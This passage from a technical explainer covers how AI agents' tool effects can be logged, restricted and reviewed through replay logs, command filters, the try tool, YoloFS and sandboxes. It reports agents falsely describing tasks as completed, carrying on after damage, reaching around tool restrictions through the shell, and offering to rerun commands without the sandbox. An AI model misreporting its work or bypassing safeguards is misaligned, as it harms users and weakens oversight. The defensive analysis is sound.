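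The runtime could instead derive the key from the tool and its arguments. In the recorded runs, this would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again, and the runtime would treat the second request as a repeat. Temporal avoids this problem because the workflow code stays the same in a retry, so Temporal can identify a call by its place in the program.

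### What an auditor cannot learn from the log

A log contains the question about the third mail and the answer "yes", but not why the model gave that answer. The mail may be a real invoice or contain a prompt injection, and an auditor can read it and form an opinion. If the model wrote an explanation, the log can include it, but the explanation is more generated text, not a record of the computation. *Faramesh* leaves the agent's reasoning out of its replay because that reasoning is opaque and unstable over time.

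The log also can't establish that an outside service did what it reported. Entry 6 records that the mail server accepted the message, which may still have ended up in a spam folder. *Proof of Execution* (2026) likewise claims only that a replay demonstrates consistency with the recorded context, not the state of the outside world. An auditor who needs to know whether the mail arrived has to ask the accounts department or obtain the mail server's records. The agent's final report can't replace these checks, because in Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

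A log complete enough for replay also stores sensitive data. The invoice program's log contains the four mails twice, once as the result of `list_mails` and once in the questions to the model. If the user deletes a mail from the mailbox, both copies remain in the log. agrepl's documentation page *Why Local-First?* lists system prompts, business logic and personal data among the things agents handle, and gives this as a reason for keeping recordings in files on the developer's computer.

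The log could store fingerprints instead of the arguments themselves, because the runtime only has to compare them, but an auditor could then no longer see what the original call contained. The results have to stay in full because the program needs them to run again. Deleting an email from an append-only log with chained records would look like tampering. An operator can avoid this by encrypting each result with its own key and chaining only the encrypted versions. Destroying the key then makes the email unreadable and leaves the chain intact, but nobody can replay the run past that result.

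## Shell commands and packages that declare no effects

Many agents, especially coding agents, do most of their work through a shell. They have one tool, such as `run_command`, that takes a line of text for the operating system to execute. The same tool can list a folder, install a package or delete every file the user owns.

A truthful label for this tool has to cover the worst of these. Under MCP's annotations, the tool would be destructive, open-world and unsafe to repeat. Its footprint would be every file and service that the computer can reach, so under the conflict rule no other call could be reordered with it. A client that acted on this label would ask the user before every command, including the one that lists a folder.

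Suppose the third invoice arrives as a PDF, and the invoice program runs a converter to get its text:

```python
text = run_command("pdftotext invoice3.pdf -")
```

The call to the converter should read one file and return its contents. But the converter is a separate program, so neither Quasar's interpreter nor a Haskell compiler can check what it does.

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once a TACIT snippet starts an outside command, the type-based guarantee is only as good as the list of permitted commands. They recommend listing specific safe commands, such as `git diff` or the Scala build tool sbt. Including sbt is questionable, because a build tool also runs code that comes with the project. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a build in which a malicious dependency reads the user's private login key and changes the shell's configuration.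 The user who approves the build sees only an ordinary build command.

### Rules that match the text of a command

Most coding agents check each command against a set of text patterns, then allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Of the six agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, five come with default rules, from 10 in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code. The 122 rules in VS Code's Copilot take up 5,600 lines of code.

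A command's effects depend not only on its text but also on the folder it runs in, the files it reads, the shell's settings and the installed version of each program. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that a model wrote to clean up its own folder. When the user runs the script from certain locations, it deletes everything the user has permission to change.

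Different commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete. A list of permitted commands can still allow harm, because a program that is harmless with some arguments may be harmful with others.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or had a flaw that would let them. In 77 reports, the shell provided a way around a restriction on the agent's other tools. Text filters contributed to the problem in 52. Most of the reports come from GitHub issues, and people rarely file an issue when a filter works, so the reports show how filters fail but not how often.

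Zhou and colleagues add that such rules suit users badly. Users usually have a policy about files in mind, such as letting the agent change anything in one folder, but the software prompts them about individual commands, which can be long and hard to read.

### Annotations for common commands

A more precise alternative is to label each command instead of the whole shell. Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues (2020), in *PaSh*, did this to speed up shell scripts by splitting their data across several processors. They sorted the commands in POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, into four classes:

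| Class | Meaning | Examples | Share of POSIX commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Handles each line separately | `grep`, `cat` | 12.7% |
| Parallelizable pure | Needs all the input, but can merge partial results | `sort`, `wc` | 8.7% |
| Non-parallelizable pure | Has to process the input in sequence | `sha1sum` | 7.3% |
| Side-effectful | Interacts with the system outside its input and output | `cp`, `whoami` | 70.4% |

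A command's developer writes the annotation once, and every script that uses the command benefits. PaSh leaves a part of a script unchanged if it lacks the information to parallelise that part safely. On 44 existing scripts, the average speed-up was 6.7 times, with results ranging from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of 61 times.

The classes are less useful for granting permissions. The largest one contains both `whoami`, which prints the user's name, and `cp`, which can overwrite a file. A command's class can also change with its options, so an annotation has to cover those too. The standard commands are only a small part of what an agent runs. Somebody would also have to annotate the PDF converter and every package's installation script, and it is often impossible to tell from the outside what these programs do.

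### Observing a command as it runs

Lamprou and colleagues' Linux tool, `try`, doesn't need commands to declare their effects. The user only has to put the word `try` in front of an unmodified command. The tool runs the command, records its changes to the file system and lets the user decide afterwards which to keep.

The tool first builds a private view of the file system from two layers. The lower layer holds the real files, which the command can read but not change. The upper layer is a temporary folder that starts empty and receives all changes. If the command edits a file, the new version goes into the upper layer and hides the original. If it deletes a file, a marker in the upper layer hides the file. The user can also hide files from the start.

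The tool then starts the command in Linux namespaces, which separate the command and any programs it starts from the rest of the system. The user can switch off the network or request a trace. To produce the trace, `try` intercepts requests to the operating system to open, create or delete files. The trace includes failed attempts to open missing files, because a program may behave differently when a file is absent.

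When the command ends, `try` compares the upper layer with the real file system and lists the differences. The user can apply all, some or none of them. The user can also store the changes under a name and run the next command on top of them, as if they had already taken effect.

With the Python version of `parse_amount` that writes a log, a run of the invoice program would end roughly like this:

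```
try python invoices.py
  /home/user/amounts.log (added)
Apply these changes?
```

The supervisor's record of external calls omitted this write. It appears here because `try` works at the boundary between the program and the operating system, so the programming language doesn't matter.

### Tests, overhead and failures

Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 workloads. They found no difference between the complete file system after a run without the tool and after a run with it whose changes they applied. When they discarded the changes, the real files stayed as they were.

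| Workloads (five of each) | Running time relative to the comparison | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times | The same script without try |
| Longer shell programs, with a trace | 1.0 to 1.7 times | The same program without try |
| Git repositories with harmful scripts | 1.0 to 1.3 times | The same operation without try |
| Standard commands, with a trace | 1.7 to 8.3 times | The same command without try |
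| Commands with their own dry-run mode | 4.9 to 82.6 times | The command's own dry run |

Lamprou and colleagues report an overhead of 1.0 to 8.3 times, a range that excludes the last row. A dry run, which only simulates the work, took 0.03 seconds on average, whereas try did the work and discarded it in 0.26 seconds. Much of the overhead is a fixed delay for each command. A test program that created no files took 165 milliseconds, mostly to set up and remove the private view. This delay would be minor for an agent that waits several seconds for each model answer.

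In the Git tests, a script that runs before each commit attempted to copy the computer's list of user accounts into the project's README file. This failed because the researchers had configured `try` to hide that list. They already knew which file the attack targeted, so the test shows that hiding a file works, but not that a user would know which one to hide.

Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against accidents, not malicious programs that recognise it and attempt to get around it. Inside the private view, a command cannot switch to another user account or send signals to processes outside, and some programs act differently because they appear to run as the administrator. If the user keeps only some of the changes, the result may be inconsistent, for example when a new file belongs in a folder that the user rejected.

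Long lists of changes are harder to review. An earlier draft, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, includes a test that the published paper omits. It covers four JavaScript packages whose installation scripts make unexpected changes to files. Each installation created between 7,391 and 8,565 files, far more than a person would check. An add-on for `try` uses a language model to summarise the changes and point out sensitive folders, but the user then depends on the model to include the change that matters.

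### What a trace can and cannot establish

A label computed by the union rule is an upper bound on what a program may do, while a trace is a lower bound because it contains only what the program did in one run. If a package's installation script deletes files only on a certain date, a trace from any other day will not show the deletion.

Specifications derived from many traces can still improve on handwritten declarations. Lamprou and colleagues ran five standard commands in 1,562 configurations and derived specifications from the traces. These matched or extended PaSh's annotations, and in three cases the traces revealed effects the annotations omitted. The traces also showed that `cp`, which PaSh classes as side-effectful, changed only the files named in its arguments. A runtime could therefore give `cp` a footprint, much as it does for `update_event`.

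A runtime can also use observed effects to run commands out of order. With try, it can start a later command early and hold back its changes. If the trace shows that the command read a file before an earlier command changed it, the runtime discards the held changes and reruns the command. This applies the conflict rule for footprints after the command has run. hS, which builds on try, works this way and ran scripts up to 9.3 times as fast.

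### Holding file changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built the same idea into YoloFS, a file system for agents. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, and it takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see which files a command changed and return to an earlier state. This addresses a common problem in the reports they collected. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

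In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit the task, but they were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less with it.

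Private copies also let an agent try several solutions at once. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, which gives each attempt its own branch, a separate view of the files. Once one attempt commits its changes, BranchFS invalidates the others. In a preliminary test, creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds and committing a small change took less than a millisecond, because BranchFS copies a file only when an attempt changes it.

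### Effects that cannot wait for review

In the example with `amounts.log`, `try` holds the change to the log file until the user decides, but the accounts department already has the mail because `try` does not hold back network traffic. Some of Lamprou and colleagues' students ran whole agent sessions under `try`, and it captured the changes to local files but not the agents' calls to email and messaging services. agrepl's proxy, by contrast, captures network traffic but not changes to local files.

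Switching off the network would stop the mail, but it would also stop `list_mails` if the mailbox is on a server, and the program could not continue. A runtime could hold back just the outgoing mail, because `send_mail` is the last call and no later step needs its result. It could not hold back a flight booking in the same way if the next step needs the booking number. It could continue with a made-up number, but later steps would then depend on a booking that does not exist.

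Reading a file can also do irreversible harm, because discarding file changes afterwards does not make a leaked password secret again. Secret leaks make up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues collected. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, while ordinary changes can wait for the final review.

The draft by Lamprou and colleagues describes a real case in which the installation script of eslint-scope 3.7.2, a JavaScript package, read the user's access tokens from a settings file and sent them over the network. Reviewing the new files afterwards would not have helped. Cutting off the network would have protected the tokens, but the installer needs it to download the package. The remaining option is to hide the settings file from the installer, which the tool can do if the user limits access to one folder.

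### Operating-system sandboxes

Operating-system sandboxes, such as those in Codex and Claude Code, limit what a process and the programs it starts can access, regardless of the language they are written in or the text of the command. Of the other agents in Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Cursor turns on a sandbox by default, Gemini CLI and Copilot offer one as an option, and OpenCode has none.

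A sandbox has no information about the task, so its limits can be too strict and too loose at the same time. In the reports, sandboxes blocked test suites and builds that needed files elsewhere on the computer. Some agents then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated prompts push users to turn it off altogether. Inside the sandbox, an agent can still delete any project file it is allowed to write to, or leak a password it is allowed to read.

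Lamprou and colleagues compare their tool, try, with bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox that Claude Code uses. The user has to configure bubblewrap before the command starts. If bubblewrap blocks a write halfway through, the command may stop with its work partly done, and any writes bubblewrap allows take effect immediately. With try, the command can finish before the user decides whether to keep its changes, but this helps only when those changes can wait.

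Zhou and colleagues describe sandboxes and language-based checks as complementary. A sandbox usually has a fixed list of folders, whereas a program can create a capability while it runs, narrow it and pass it to a subagent. A capability can also represent something the operating system does not treat as a unit, such as all the files on one branch of a Git project. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox to TACIT where security is critical.

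Types and sandboxes are both useful for the invoice program. The type of `sendTotal` limits what the model's code can send, but not what the PDF converter can do. A sandbox around the converter can block its access to the network and to every file except `invoice3.pdf`. A sandbox around the whole program would have to allow connections to the mail server, and it could not distinguish an email to the accounts department from one to a stranger.
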